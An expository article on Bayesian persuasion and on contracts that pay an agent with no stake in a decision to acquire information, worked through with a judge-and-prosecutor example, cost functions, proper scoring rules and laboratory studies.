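# Bayesian persuasion and paid information: what changes when the sender has no stake in the decision

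## What are the two models, and what does it mean to have no stake?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from information economics, which studies what people know when they make decisions and how they come to know it. A sender chooses what a receiver will find out. The receiver then acts, and the sender cares which action the receiver takes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the standard version, and a large literature has grown from it.

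In a different model, a decision maker, here called the principal, pays an agent to produce information. The agent has no stake in what she decides. He wants the fee and would rather not do the work. A sender who cares about the decision will investigate without being asked, but he has a reason to design the investigation to favor the decision he wants. The agent has no reason to slant the investigation or to do it thoroughly.

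The two models share most of their mathematics, so we can replace the sender's interest in the decision with a payment and work out what he then chooses to learn and report.

### A judge and a verdict

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example can illustrate both models. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, who is either guilty or innocent. Guilt and innocence are the two *states*, the possible values of the unknown fact on which the right decision depends. Before hearing any evidence, the judge gives guilt a probability of 0.3, which is her *prior*. Her payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one.

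Evidence moves her from the prior to a *posterior* x, the probability she gives to guilt after seeing the evidence. Convicting then gives her an expected payoff of x, and acquitting gives her 1 − x, so her *value function*, her best expected payoff at each posterior, is max(x, 1 − x). Its graph is a V, with a height of 1 at either end, where she is certain, and 0.5 in the middle, where guilt and innocence are equally likely. With no evidence, she acquits and is right 70 percent of the time. If she knew the truth, she would always be right, so perfect information is worth 0.3 to her.

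Under these payoffs, jailing an innocent person is exactly as bad as freeing a guilty one. This assumption sets the judge's threshold for conviction at a 0.5 probability of guilt and keeps the arithmetic simple, though few criminal courts would accept it.

### From experiments to posteriors

An *experiment* is any procedure that produces information about the state. In a criminal case, it includes choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, it gives the probability of each result if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent.

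If a forensic test comes back positive for 70 percent of guilty defendants and 10 percent of innocent ones, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of guilt is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75 after a positive result. After a negative result, which has probability 0.72, it is 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125. The judge convicts after a positive and acquits after a negative, and her expected payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.84.

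The average of the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.3, which equals the prior. This holds for every experiment, and a distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is called *Bayes-plausible*. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the intuition that someone who expects new evidence to raise her belief on average should have raised it already.

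The converse also holds, and the analysis relies on it more. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to 0.3, there is an experiment that produces it, which can be found by running Bayes' rule backwards. The probability of a result in a given state equals the posterior probability of that state after the result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. For a positive result, this gives 0.75 × 0.28 / 0.3 = 0.7 if the defendant is guilty and 0.25 × 0.28 / 0.7 = 0.1 if the defendant is innocent, which match the test's original figures.

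The judge's verdict depends on the evidence only through her posterior. Two investigations that lead to the same posteriors with the same probabilities are therefore interchangeable for everyone whose payoff depends on the verdict and the truth. Choosing an investigation amounts to choosing a set of posteriors whose probability-weighted average is the prior, 0.3, so there is no need to search through every possible subpoena and laboratory test. With two possible results, this means picking one posterior below 0.3 and one above, which together determine the probability of each result.

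### Which experiments tell more, and what they cost

One experiment is *more informative* than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if it is at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever her payoffs and prior. Blackwell's theorem shows that this is equivalent to the less informative experiment being a garbled version of the other, which can be checked without considering every decision maker. Suppose a careless clerk records half of all positive tests as negative. The garbled test yields a posterior of 0.75 with probability 0.14 and about 0.23 otherwise, and the judge's expected payoff drops from 0.84 to 0.77. No decision maker could prefer the clerk's version, because anyone with the original results could garble them in the same way. In terms of posteriors, the more informative experiment spreads out each posterior of the less informative one while keeping its average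 the same.

Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. Suppose one leads to posteriors of 0 and 0.6, each half the time, and another leads to 0.2 with probability 0.875 and 1 with probability 0.125. Someone who will act only when sure of innocence can use only the first experiment, and someone who will act only when sure of guilt can use only the second. An experiment can also be informative but useless to a particular person. Our judge learns something from an experiment that moves her to 0.2 or 0.4, but she acquits either way.

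Learning usually costs something, in money or in effort. The contracting literature mostly works with a *posterior-separable cost*, which Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, describes as a price attached to each posterior. The cost of an experiment is the average price of the posteriors it leads to:

C = E[c(x)]

*Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2025) sets out the usual conditions on the price function c. It is zero at the prior, so an experiment that reveals nothing is free. It is also convex, so a more informative experiment, which spreads the posteriors out more, never has a lower average price. Two forms of c are common, and in both, the positive number κ measures how hard the agent finds it to learn.

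- **Quadratic:** c(x) = κ(x − 0.3)². The cost is κ times the variance of the posterior.
- **Entropy:** c(x) = κ[H(0.3) − H(x)], where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). H measures uncertainty. It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, and the cost is κ times the average fall in uncertainty.

With κ = 1, the forensic test costs about 0.079 on the quadratic form and full revelation of the truth costs 0.21. On the entropy form, they cost 0.182 and 0.611. The two forms use different units, so we compare ratios. The test costs 37.5 percent as much as full revelation on the quadratic form but about 30 percent on the entropy form, where the last steps towards certainty cost relatively more.

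The entropy formula gives the posterior 0.5 a negative price, because a judge at 0.5 is less sure than she was at 0.3. This does not matter. As de Oliveira and Mensch note, adding to c any straight-line function of x that equals zero at the prior leaves the cost of every experiment unchanged, since x averages 0.3 under all of them. A suitable line makes every price non-negative.

A more serious reservation is that both formulas make the cost of a test depend on the prior. A test costs nothing to someone who is already certain of the answer, although a laboratory would charge her the same fee as anyone else. Liang observes that economists often interpret costs of this kind as the effort of processing information, and use costs that don't depend on the prior for physically producing it. The difference matters little while the prior stays at 0.3, but it would matter for any claim about how the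 cost of a given test changes with the judge's prior.

### The two models side by side

In the persuasion model, the sender is a prosecutor who gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation and must by law report its full outcome to the judge, who also knows how he designed it. No money passes between them. By choosing the investigation well, he can get her to convict 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

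Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, place this in a wider class of problems in which a designer commits to a rule for giving out information before the state is realised and has no other control over what people do. The designer doesn't need to learn the state. For example, a prosecutor can set up an investigation whose results depend on whether the defendant is guilty without ever finding out whether he is.

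The commitment is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it for prosecutors by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires them to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also show that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so the model at least gives an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve.

In the contracting model, the judge is a principal who cannot investigate and hires an agent who can. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) studies a version in which the agent may choose any experiment. The principal first offers a contract, which lists the reports the agent may make and what she will pay for each report in each state. If he accepts, he chooses an experiment and sees its result, both in private. Then he either reports or walks away. Later the true state comes to light, and she pays him the amount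 listed for his report in that state. This kind of payment rule is called a *scoring rule*.

The agent can't prove what he found. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, a football scout writes to FC Barcelona about a player's balance and running style. The club can read the report but can't check that the scout believes it or that he watched the match carefully.

| | Persuasion | Contracting |
|---|---|---|
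| Who chooses the experiment | The sender, in the open | The agent, in private |
| Who commits to what | The sender, to an experiment and to a truthful report of its result | The principal, to a schedule of payments |
| Who bears the cost of learning | Nobody; experiments are free in the basic model | The agent |
| Whether money changes hands | No | Yes |
| What the decision maker observes | The experiment and its result | The agent's report and, later, the true state |
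| What the producer of information maximises | His expected payoff from the receiver's action | His expected payment minus his cost of learning |
| What the decision maker maximises | Her expected payoff from her action | Her expected payoff from her action minus the expected payment |

The contracting model is the older of the two. Whitmeyer and Zhang trace it to three papers from the 1980s. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, studied an executive who must work to find out which projects are profitable and then pick one. He found that the executive and the principal will not always agree on which is best. Demski and Sappington (1987) supplied the label "delegated expertise" in their paper *Delegated Expertise*. Their main point, as Clark and Reggiani (2021) summarise it in *Contracts for acquiring information*, was that unverifiable research also distorts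 the decision that follows, because the outcome of the decision is evidence of how well the agent did the research. The agent in Osband (1989), *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, is closest to the judge's investigator. He makes no decision and only forecasts the mean of an uncertain quantity. He can sharpen the forecast at a cost that nobody else can verify, and he must have a reason both to learn and to tell the truth.

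### What "no stake" means

An agent's payoff in these models has three parts: his payment under the contract, his cost of learning, and the value he places on the outcome itself. Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) write the three separately in *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*. Let s(a, ω) be the third part when the decision maker takes action a and the state is ω. The agent has *no stake* if s(a, ω) is the same for every action and state. His choices then depend only on expected payment minus the cost of learning.

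A stake here means a preference about the decision that the sender has before signing any contract. A recruiter who earns a commission when the firm hires her candidate wants him hired, but she has no stake in this sense, because the contract created that wish and a different contract would remove it.

Suppose the agent cares about the state but not about the verdict. For example, the investigator is fond of the defendant and would be happier by 5 units if the man were innocent. At posterior x, this is worth 5(1 − x) to him, which is linear in x. Its expected value is 5 × (0.28 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.875) = 3.5 under the forensic test and 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 with no test. Every experiment gives the same value because the payoff is linear and the posterior always averages to the prior. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues call such payoffs "Bayes-linear" and note that they do not change the ranking of experiments.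 The investigator therefore behaves as if he did not care whether the defendant was innocent. By the same reasoning, Clark and Reggiani argue that a payment that depends only on the state does not change what the agent does, since he has no control over the state.

Defining "no stake" as an expected payoff that is a straight line in x works in Youmbi Fotso and colleagues' model, where the receiver automatically sees the result of the experiment and the agent cannot alter it. The definition fails once the agent can lie. Suppose a civil judge sets damages in proportion to x, and an investigator prefers high damages. Under honest reporting, the investigator's expected payoff is a straight line in x, so he is indifferent between all experiments. But if the judge takes the investigator's word for it, the investigator does best to report x = 1 every time. When the report is only the agent's word,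 it is safer to use the stricter definition, which requires s to be the same across actions as well as states.

Having no stake in the decision does not make the agent honest. An investigator who earns 10 units for every report of guilt and nothing for a report of innocence will report guilt every time without testing anything, even if he doesn't care about the verdict itself. If he earns a flat fee instead, he gains nothing by lying, but he skips the test because it takes effort and doesn't raise his pay. The prosecutor has an obvious stake but reports truthfully because the model doesn't allow misreporting.

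Having no stake is also different from being neutral. An agent with no stake doesn't care whether an innocent person goes to prison. An investigator who wants the right verdict favours neither side, but he does have a stake. His payoff from the verdict is max(x, 1 − x), the same as the judge's. With the quadratic cost and κ = 1, running the forensic test raises that payoff by 0.14 and costs him 0.079, so he would rather run it unpaid than do nothing. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues prove the general version: if the agent's payoff from the outcome equals the principal's, plus or minus a constant, a flat fee is enough to make him willing to choose the experiment she would have chosen herself.

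The prosecutor has a stake in the judge's decision, even though he is as indifferent to the truth as a sender with no stake. His payoff depends only on the action, and a conviction is worth 1 to him whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts when her posterior x is at least 0.5, so his payoff is 0 below that point and 1 from there upward. Because this payoff is neither constant nor a straight line in x, different experiments are worth different amounts to him before anyone offers him a fee.

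## How does a sender who cares about the action choose what to reveal?

The prosecutor may choose any set of posteriors that averages to 0.3. If he investigates nothing, the judge's belief stays at 0.3 and she acquits everyone. If he reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. He can get her to convict more defendants by designing an investigation that gives some innocent defendants the same result as the guilty ones.

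### Finding the best experiment

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best design from a graph. They begin with the sender's value function:

v(x) = the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior x and takes her best action

If the receiver is indifferent between two actions, the model assumes she takes the one the sender prefers. The prosecutor's graph is a single step, from 0 up to 1 at x = 0.5.

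An experiment with two possible posteriors gives two points on the graph, which can be joined with a straight line. The height of the line at the prior of 0.3 is the sender's expected payoff, because the weights that make the posteriors average to 0.3 also average the two heights. The forensic test from the previous section leads to posteriors of 0.125, where v is 0, and 0.75, where v is 1. The line between those points has a height of 0.28 at the prior, which is the probability of a positive test and hence of a conviction.

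The sender wants the line that passes highest over the prior. The greatest height that any such line reaches at each x defines a function V, the lowest concave function on or above v. This is the *concavification* of v, a name that Kamenica and Gentzkow take from Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games. The sender's best payoff from any experiment is V at the prior, and he gains from persuasion exactly when V is higher than v there.

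For the prosecutor, V(x) = 2x up to 0.5 and V(x) = 1 beyond it. At the prior, V is 0.6 and v is 0. The line that reaches 0.6 runs from v(0) = 0 to v(0.5) = 1, so his best experiment leads to a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time. Changing either posterior while holding the other fixed would lower that rate. For example, it would fall to 40 percent if the incriminating result moved her to 0.75 instead of 0.5, and to 47 percent if the exonerating result left her at 0.125 instead of 0.

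We can work out the investigation by running Bayes' rule backwards. A guilty defendant produces the incriminating result with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1, and an innocent one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminating result is right half the time, and she convicts when she sees one.

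### What the judge gets out of it

She is right about all 40 of the defendants she acquits and about 30 of the 60 she convicts. That is 70 correct verdicts out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence. At a belief of 0.5 she is indifferent between the two verdicts, and the evidence never makes her strictly prefer to convict, so what she learns about the defendants doesn't make her verdicts more accurate.

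A stricter standard of proof doesn't help the judge. Suppose she convicts only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely, and her payoffs make this the right threshold. The prosecutor then aims for posteriors of 0 and 0.9, and the conviction rate drops to 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. Only a tenth of the people she convicts are innocent. The evidence is much better, but she still gains nothing from it under her stricter payoffs, because the prosecutor again provides only enough to make her indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

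Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in a model of a firm that decides how much customers can learn about a product before buying. The firm's best free trial separates people who are sure the product isn't for them from people who are only just willing to buy. A car salesman might tell some customers to look elsewhere, which makes the rest more willing to pay. The firm ends up with all the gains from trade.

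At a posterior of 0.5, even a little extra evidence of her own would help the judge decide. If the prosecutor expects her to have some, his value function is no longer a single step, and he may no longer want to leave her exactly indifferent.

### When persuasion gains the sender anything

The shape of v settles some cases at once. If v is concave, no line between two points on the graph passes above it, and the sender does best to reveal nothing. If v is strictly convex, he does best to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both with a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician wants to set a policy equal to ω, the socially best level, and the lobbyist wants it set at

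αω + (1 − α)ω*

where ω* is a fixed level higher than any the politician would choose, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to the social optimum. After we drop terms whose average is the same under every experiment, his value function is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation of ω. When α is above one half, this is convex and he pays for a fully revealing study. When α is below one half, it is concave and he commissions nothing. At exactly one half, every study is worth the same to him. How extreme his target ω* is makes no difference, since its effect on his average payoff is the same whatever the politician learns.

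The prosecutor's step function is neither concave nor convex. When the receiver has a finite number of actions, a sender with this kind of payoff will gain if two conditions hold. The first is that there is some belief he would want to share if he held it privately. The second is that the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, so slightly worse news doesn't change what she does. The prosecutor meets both conditions. Bad news doesn't hurt him, because the judge was going to acquit anyway, and good news can win him a conviction. If the prior were 0.5 or higher, she would convict by default and he would have nothing to gain.

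The sender also never needs more results than the receiver has actions. Suppose two results both lead the judge to convict. If the prosecutor merged them into one, the judge would still convict, since convicting was best after each of them. Each result can therefore serve as a recommendation that the receiver follows. The number of states sets another limit. With two states, the highest point above the prior lies on a line between two points of the graph, so two posteriors are enough. With three states, the graph is a surface and the highest point lies on a triangle, so three posteriors are enough. In general, the sender needs no more posteriors than there are states.

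Drawing the graph becomes impractical with more than three states. *Persuasion and Matching* describes good progress on problems where both sides care only about the average of the unknown quantity, but describes the general case as much less well understood.

### What commitment adds

The judge convicts at 0.5 because she trusts that the result came from the investigation the prosecutor announced. If he instead learned the truth privately and could claim anything, he would always claim guilt, so she would ignore him and convict nobody. If he could hide evidence but not fake it, he would prove guilt whenever the defendant was guilty. The judge would then treat his silence as a sign of innocence and convict exactly the guilty 30 percent. Commitment raises the conviction rate to 60 percent in both cases, though the prosecutor reveals more than he would if he could lie and less than he would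 if he could only hide evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor doesn't have to commit to disclosing his results, provided the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify anything he tells her. He also has no reason to keep investigating once he has a result, because the exonerating result is conclusive and the incriminating one already secures a conviction. Medical research comes close to meeting these conditions, since the major journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients.

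Hidden tests are a more serious problem. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, let the sender commit publicly to one experiment, then run others in private and disclose only the outcomes he likes. Only he knows how many extra experiments he can run. They show that no equilibrium gives him his full-commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about that number and if selective disclosure could help him after the experiment he would have chosen under full commitment. The second condition fails for the prosecutor in our example, because further tests could not improve his position at a posterior of 0 or 0.5. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses all his experiments freely and can hide what he finds, but he can still reach the full-commitment payoff under fairly general conditions.

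### Laboratory evidence

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people use commitment in this way. They recruited 384 students at New York University for a game much like the prosecutor's. The receiver guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of one red ball and two blue ones. She earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 whenever she guessed red. In theory, a fully committed sender should report red for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, and the receiver should then guess red two thirds of the time.

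The sender began by announcing a plan giving the probability of each message for each colour. She then learned the colour and could secretly revise the plan. The receiver's message came from the announced plan with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise, so ρ measured how far the sender could commit. Fréchette and colleagues set ρ at 0.2, 0.8 or 1. In half of the treatments the sender could lie about the colour, and in the rest she could withhold it but not lie. Each student played 25 rounds in one treatment, with a new random partner each time, and the analysis covers the last ten rounds.

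The measure of how much the senders revealed was the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would have made. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
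| Sender can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, senders who could lie revealed more as commitment (ρ) rose, and senders who could only withhold information revealed less. But the sizes did not match the predictions. Under full commitment, the ability to lie should make no difference, yet the observed correlations were 0.34 and 0.77.

Much of this gap seems to come from senders who ignored their own power to commit. When ρ was 0.8 and senders could lie, about 46 percent of the strategies were close to the theory. In another 30 percent, the sender said red whatever the colour, in both the announced plan and the revision, which made the announcement worthless. When senders could only withhold, a third of the strategies showed the same habit, but there it revealed the colour. Fréchette and colleagues call this "commitment blindness". We can't tell from their design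 whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

The receivers were not perfect Bayesians either. They became more likely to guess red as the evidence for red got stronger, instead of switching at 0.5. Against such receivers, a fully committed sender who could lie would have earned the most with a correlation of about 0.60, more than the theory recommends and much more than senders revealed. A real prosecutor would probably also want to leave some margin above the judge's threshold.

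Nguyen (2017), as summarised by Fréchette and colleagues, made the sender's task easier by offering a short menu of ready-made strategies, and a large fraction of senders chose well given how receivers behaved. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, compared persuasion with money as ways to influence someone's choice, and found that the people trying to influence the choice did better with persuasion. The money in that study paid for the choice itself rather than for finding things out, so we can infer little from the result about contracts for information.

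In the newest laboratory study, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders who already knew the state chose which pieces of verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the evidence from outside the laboratory "quite sparse". One obstacle is that researchers often don't know what the sender wants in those settings, and the paper derives a test of the theory that doesn't require them to know.

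### When investigating costs something

So far the prosecutor has investigated for free. The graph works because his payoff depends only on where the judge's belief ends up, and a cost that depends on the experiment as a whole could break that link. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, show that the method survives if the cost is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty. With a posterior-separable cost, the reason is short:

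E[v(x)] − E[c(x)] = E[v(x) − c(x)]

The sender subtracts the price c(x) from his value function at every posterior and concavifies the difference. This method doesn't cover some reasonable costs, such as Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of a test with two results whose cost is the sum of its accuracy rates in the two states.

Take the quadratic cost, c(x) = κ(x − 0.3)². The prosecutor still wants the upper posterior at 0.5, because going higher costs more and wins him nothing. Call the lower posterior l. The probability of conviction is then (0.3 − l) / (0.5 − l), and the variance of the posterior is 0.2 × (0.3 − l), so he maximises

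(0.3 − l) / (0.5 − l) − 0.2κ(0.3 − l)

Setting the derivative to zero gives l = 0.5 − 1/√κ. If κ is 4 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so he keeps l at 0 and runs the same investigation as when it was free. At κ = 9, l is 0.17 and the conviction rate is 40 percent. He no longer seeks conclusive proof of innocence, so 10 of the 30 guilty defendants are acquitted. At κ = 25 or above, he does not investigate.

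With the entropy cost, the sender never chooses a signal that conclusively proves innocence at any positive κ, because certainty is too costly. At κ = 2, the lower posterior is 0.10 and the conviction rate is 50 percent. Once κ reaches about 11.5, the sender reveals nothing.

Gentzkow and Kamenica work through a similar example, but they measure the fall in entropy from a fixed 50–50 belief, so that the cost of a given test doesn't depend on the prior. For κ = 2, their draft reports a lower posterior of 0.15 and a conviction rate of 43 percent. However, it weights each result by its probability under the 0.3 prior, while its definition of cost uses the probability under the 50–50 belief. The correct weights give about 0.13 and 46 percent.

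The judge's payoff is 0.7 at every cost level in these examples because the evidence never moves her past indifference. In other settings, the cost does affect the receiver. If she and the sender want the same thing, a higher cost hurts her because she learns less. Gentzkow and Kamenica also construct a case in which a higher cost helps her by leading the sender to reveal something he would otherwise have withheld.

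### Shrinking the stake

Now suppose a conviction is worth β to the prosecutor instead of 1, and let β fall towards zero.

If information is free, the prosecutor's value function and its concavification both shrink by the factor β, so the best experiment stays the same. A prosecutor who values a conviction at a millionth of a unit still runs the investigation that convicts 60 percent of defendants. When β reaches zero, both functions are flat and every experiment is worth the same to him. The model then allows anything from no investigation to full revelation, with the judge's payoff between 0.7 and 1. We could assume that an indifferent prosecutor does whatever is best for the judge, but he would stop doing so if investigating had any cost to him.

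With a cost, the prosecutor's value function is βv(x) − c(x). Dividing by β doesn't change which experiment is best, so halving his stake has the same effect on his choice as doubling his cost. With the quadratic cost and κ = 1, the lower posterior is 0.5 − √β, or 0 once β is 0.25 or more.

| Value of a conviction (β) | Posteriors | Conviction rate | Spent on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 0.06 |
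| 0.16 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 0.09 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 33% | 0.02 |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 20% | 0.01 |
| 0.04 or less | 0.3 only | 0% | 0 |

As the value of a conviction falls, the prosecutor stops investigating well before it reaches zero. The posterior 0.5 costs 0.2² = 0.04, so he has no reason to investigate if a conviction is worth 0.04 or less. With the entropy cost and κ = 1, the cut-off is about 0.087.

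The exact cut-off depends on the example, but in every case a sender with no stake in the decision does best to learn nothing. A sender never spends more on learning than the most that the decision could be worth to him, so his spending goes to zero as his stake does. When his stake is zero, his payoff is minus the cost of whatever he learns.

The judge loses nothing when this prosecutor gives up, because his evidence was worth nothing to her. But knowing the truth would be worth 0.3 to her, and finding it out would cost only 0.21 under the quadratic cost with κ = 1. An investigator who doesn't care about the verdict won't bear that cost unless she pays him, and the payment has to depend on what he reports.

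## What does an agent with no stake maximise once he is paid?

The judge now hires an investigator with no stake in the verdict and pays him according to his report and the true state. Write t(m, ω) for the payment after report m when the state turns out to be ω. The investigator chooses an experiment, and a report for each of its results, to maximise

E[t(m, ω)] − κE[c(x)]

This is his expected payment minus his cost of learning. The verdict appears nowhere in it.

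Under a flat fee F, the agent's payoff is F − κE[c(x)], which is highest when he learns nothing. A larger fee makes him more willing to accept the job but gives him no more reason to learn anything. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2018) makes the same point about expert forecasters, who have no incentive to be accurate when paid a fixed price.

Paying 10 for each correct report of guilt and nothing otherwise also fails, because the investigator then reports guilt whatever he believes. His expected payment is 10x, where x is the probability he assigns to guilt. Because this is linear in x, it averages 3 under every experiment, so he has no reason to run one.

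### A contract is a decision problem

The investigator needs at least two reports to choose between, and the better choice has to depend on what he finds. At posterior x, report m earns him

x·t(m, guilty) + (1 − x)·t(m, innocent)

on average. Plotted against x, each report is a straight line. He picks whichever line is highest at his posterior, so his gross value is the upper edge of all the lines together, which is always a convex function. Whitmeyer and Zhang subtract the cost of learning to get the agent's value function:

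W(x) = (best expected payment on the menu at x) − κc(x)

As the prosecutor did, the agent concavifies W and takes the value of the concavified function at the prior. Whitmeyer and Zhang then use a result from Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), who showed that the best posteriors are the points where W touches the straight line that lies on or above it and passes through that value at the prior. Honest reporting requires no extra payment, because at each of those points the agent sends the report that pays best given what he believes, and the judge, who knows the contract, can work out which posterior lies behind each report.

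Take a contract that pays 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one, and let the cost be 1.25(x − 0.3)². A report of guilt is worth x and a report of innocence is worth 1 − x. The investigator's gross value is max(x, 1 − x), the same V-shaped function as the judge's own payoff, and

W(x) = max(x, 1 − x) − 1.25(x − 0.3)²

The graph of W has two humps with a dip at 0.5, where the V has its point. The straight line 0.9 − 0.5x rests on both humps, touching them at 0.1 and 0.9. For these posteriors to average to the prior of 0.3, the lower one must have probability 0.75 and the upper one 0.25. The investigator is right 90 percent of the time whichever report he makes, so he earns 0.9 and keeps 0.75 after spending 0.15 on learning. If he had skipped the work and reported innocence, he would have kept 0.7. If he had learned the whole truth, he would have earned 1, spent 0.2625 and kept 0.7375.

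The investigator's test incriminates three quarters of guilty defendants and one in 28 innocent defendants. The prosecutor, facing the same cost, would still choose posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and the judge's verdicts would be no better than if she had no evidence. With the investigator's reports, she is right 90 percent of the time. However, she pays him 0.9 on average for verdicts worth 0.9 to her, which leaves her with nothing. Without him she would have had 0.7. She could reduce every payment by the same amount without changing his choice of experiment, but the size of the reduction depends on whether she can fine him.

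The size of the reward determines how much information the agent gathers. If a correct report pays b, the two humps of W touch the line at 0.5 − b/2.5 and 0.5 + b/2.5, as long as the prior lies between those points and both points lie between 0 and 1.

| Payment for a correct report | Posteriors | Reports that are correct | Expected payment | Cost of learning | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
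| 0.50 | 0.3 only | 70% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.0625 | 0.5375 |
| 1.00 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 0 and 1 | 100% | 1.25 | 0.2625 | 0.9875 |

At 0.5 or below, the investigator reports innocence without looking. He is right 70 percent of the time that way, and the reward for doing better is too small to justify the work.

If the agent can leave after seeing his result, leaving works like an extra report that the principal didn't put on the menu, with a flat payment equal to his outside option. Whitmeyer and Zhang give an example with a prior of 0.6, κ = 2 and an outside option worth 0.65. Their contract pays about 1 for a correct report and almost nothing for a wrong one. If the agent had to report, he would learn until his posterior was either 0.25 or 0.75, and he would expect to net exactly 0.65. But he can net about 0.66 by learning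 less, with posteriors of roughly 0.52 and 0.77, then reporting after the higher one and leaving after the lower one. He then leaves about two times in three, and the principal doesn't get the experiment the contract was meant to produce.

### Scoring rules

So far the menu has had two reports. A scoring rule usually has a report for every probability between 0 and 1, and the agent names his posterior. Statisticians knew how to make him name it truthfully long before economists added the cost of learning to the problem. John McCarthy stated the result in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971.

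Start with any convex function G(x). For a report r, draw the tangent to G at r, and pay the agent the height of that tangent at x = 1 if the defendant is guilty and at x = 0 if he is innocent. An agent who believes x and reports r then expects

G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

which is the height of the tangent at x. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so he can never expect more than G(x), and he gets G(x) by reporting r = x. If G is strictly convex, every other report earns him less. Savage's theorem adds that no other proper scoring rules exist: each one comes from a convex function in this way.

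Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, point out that this covers every menu of state-dependent payments, including menus with no reference to probabilities. An agent who picks an item from the menu reveals something about his belief, so the principal could instead ask for the belief and pick the item for him. The contract that pays 1 for a correct report is the scoring rule whose G is the V-shaped function max(x, 1 − x). It is proper but not strictly proper, because agents with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9 want the same payments and have no reason to reveal which posterior they hold.

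The best-known strictly proper rule, the quadratic rule, pays an agent who reports a probability of guilt r A − B(1 − r)² if the defendant is guilty and A − Br² if he is innocent. If the agent believes the probability is x and reports it honestly, he expects A − Bx(1 − x). Reporting r instead lowers his expected payment by B(r − x)².

Proper scoring rules assume the expert already has a belief worth reporting. Braverman and Oshri object that many experts don't. A doctor with an expensive test has no special opinion about a patient until she runs it. An investigator who hasn't investigated can satisfy any proper scoring rule by truthfully reporting his prior of 0.3.

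The convexity of G gives the agent a reason to investigate. The average of G over a spread of posteriors is at least its value at the prior, so better information raises his expected payment. Clemen's *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* builds on this by treating such rules as contracts that reward expertise as well as honesty. But the cost of learning is also convex, so the agent gains from spreading out his posteriors only where G curves more sharply than the cost does.

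With the quadratic rule and the quadratic cost, the second derivative of W is 2B − 2κ at every posterior. The investigator therefore learns nothing if B is less than κ, learns everything if B is greater, and is indifferent between experiments if the two are equal. The judge can't use this rule to make him strictly prefer posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, although the cruder contract with two reports did so.

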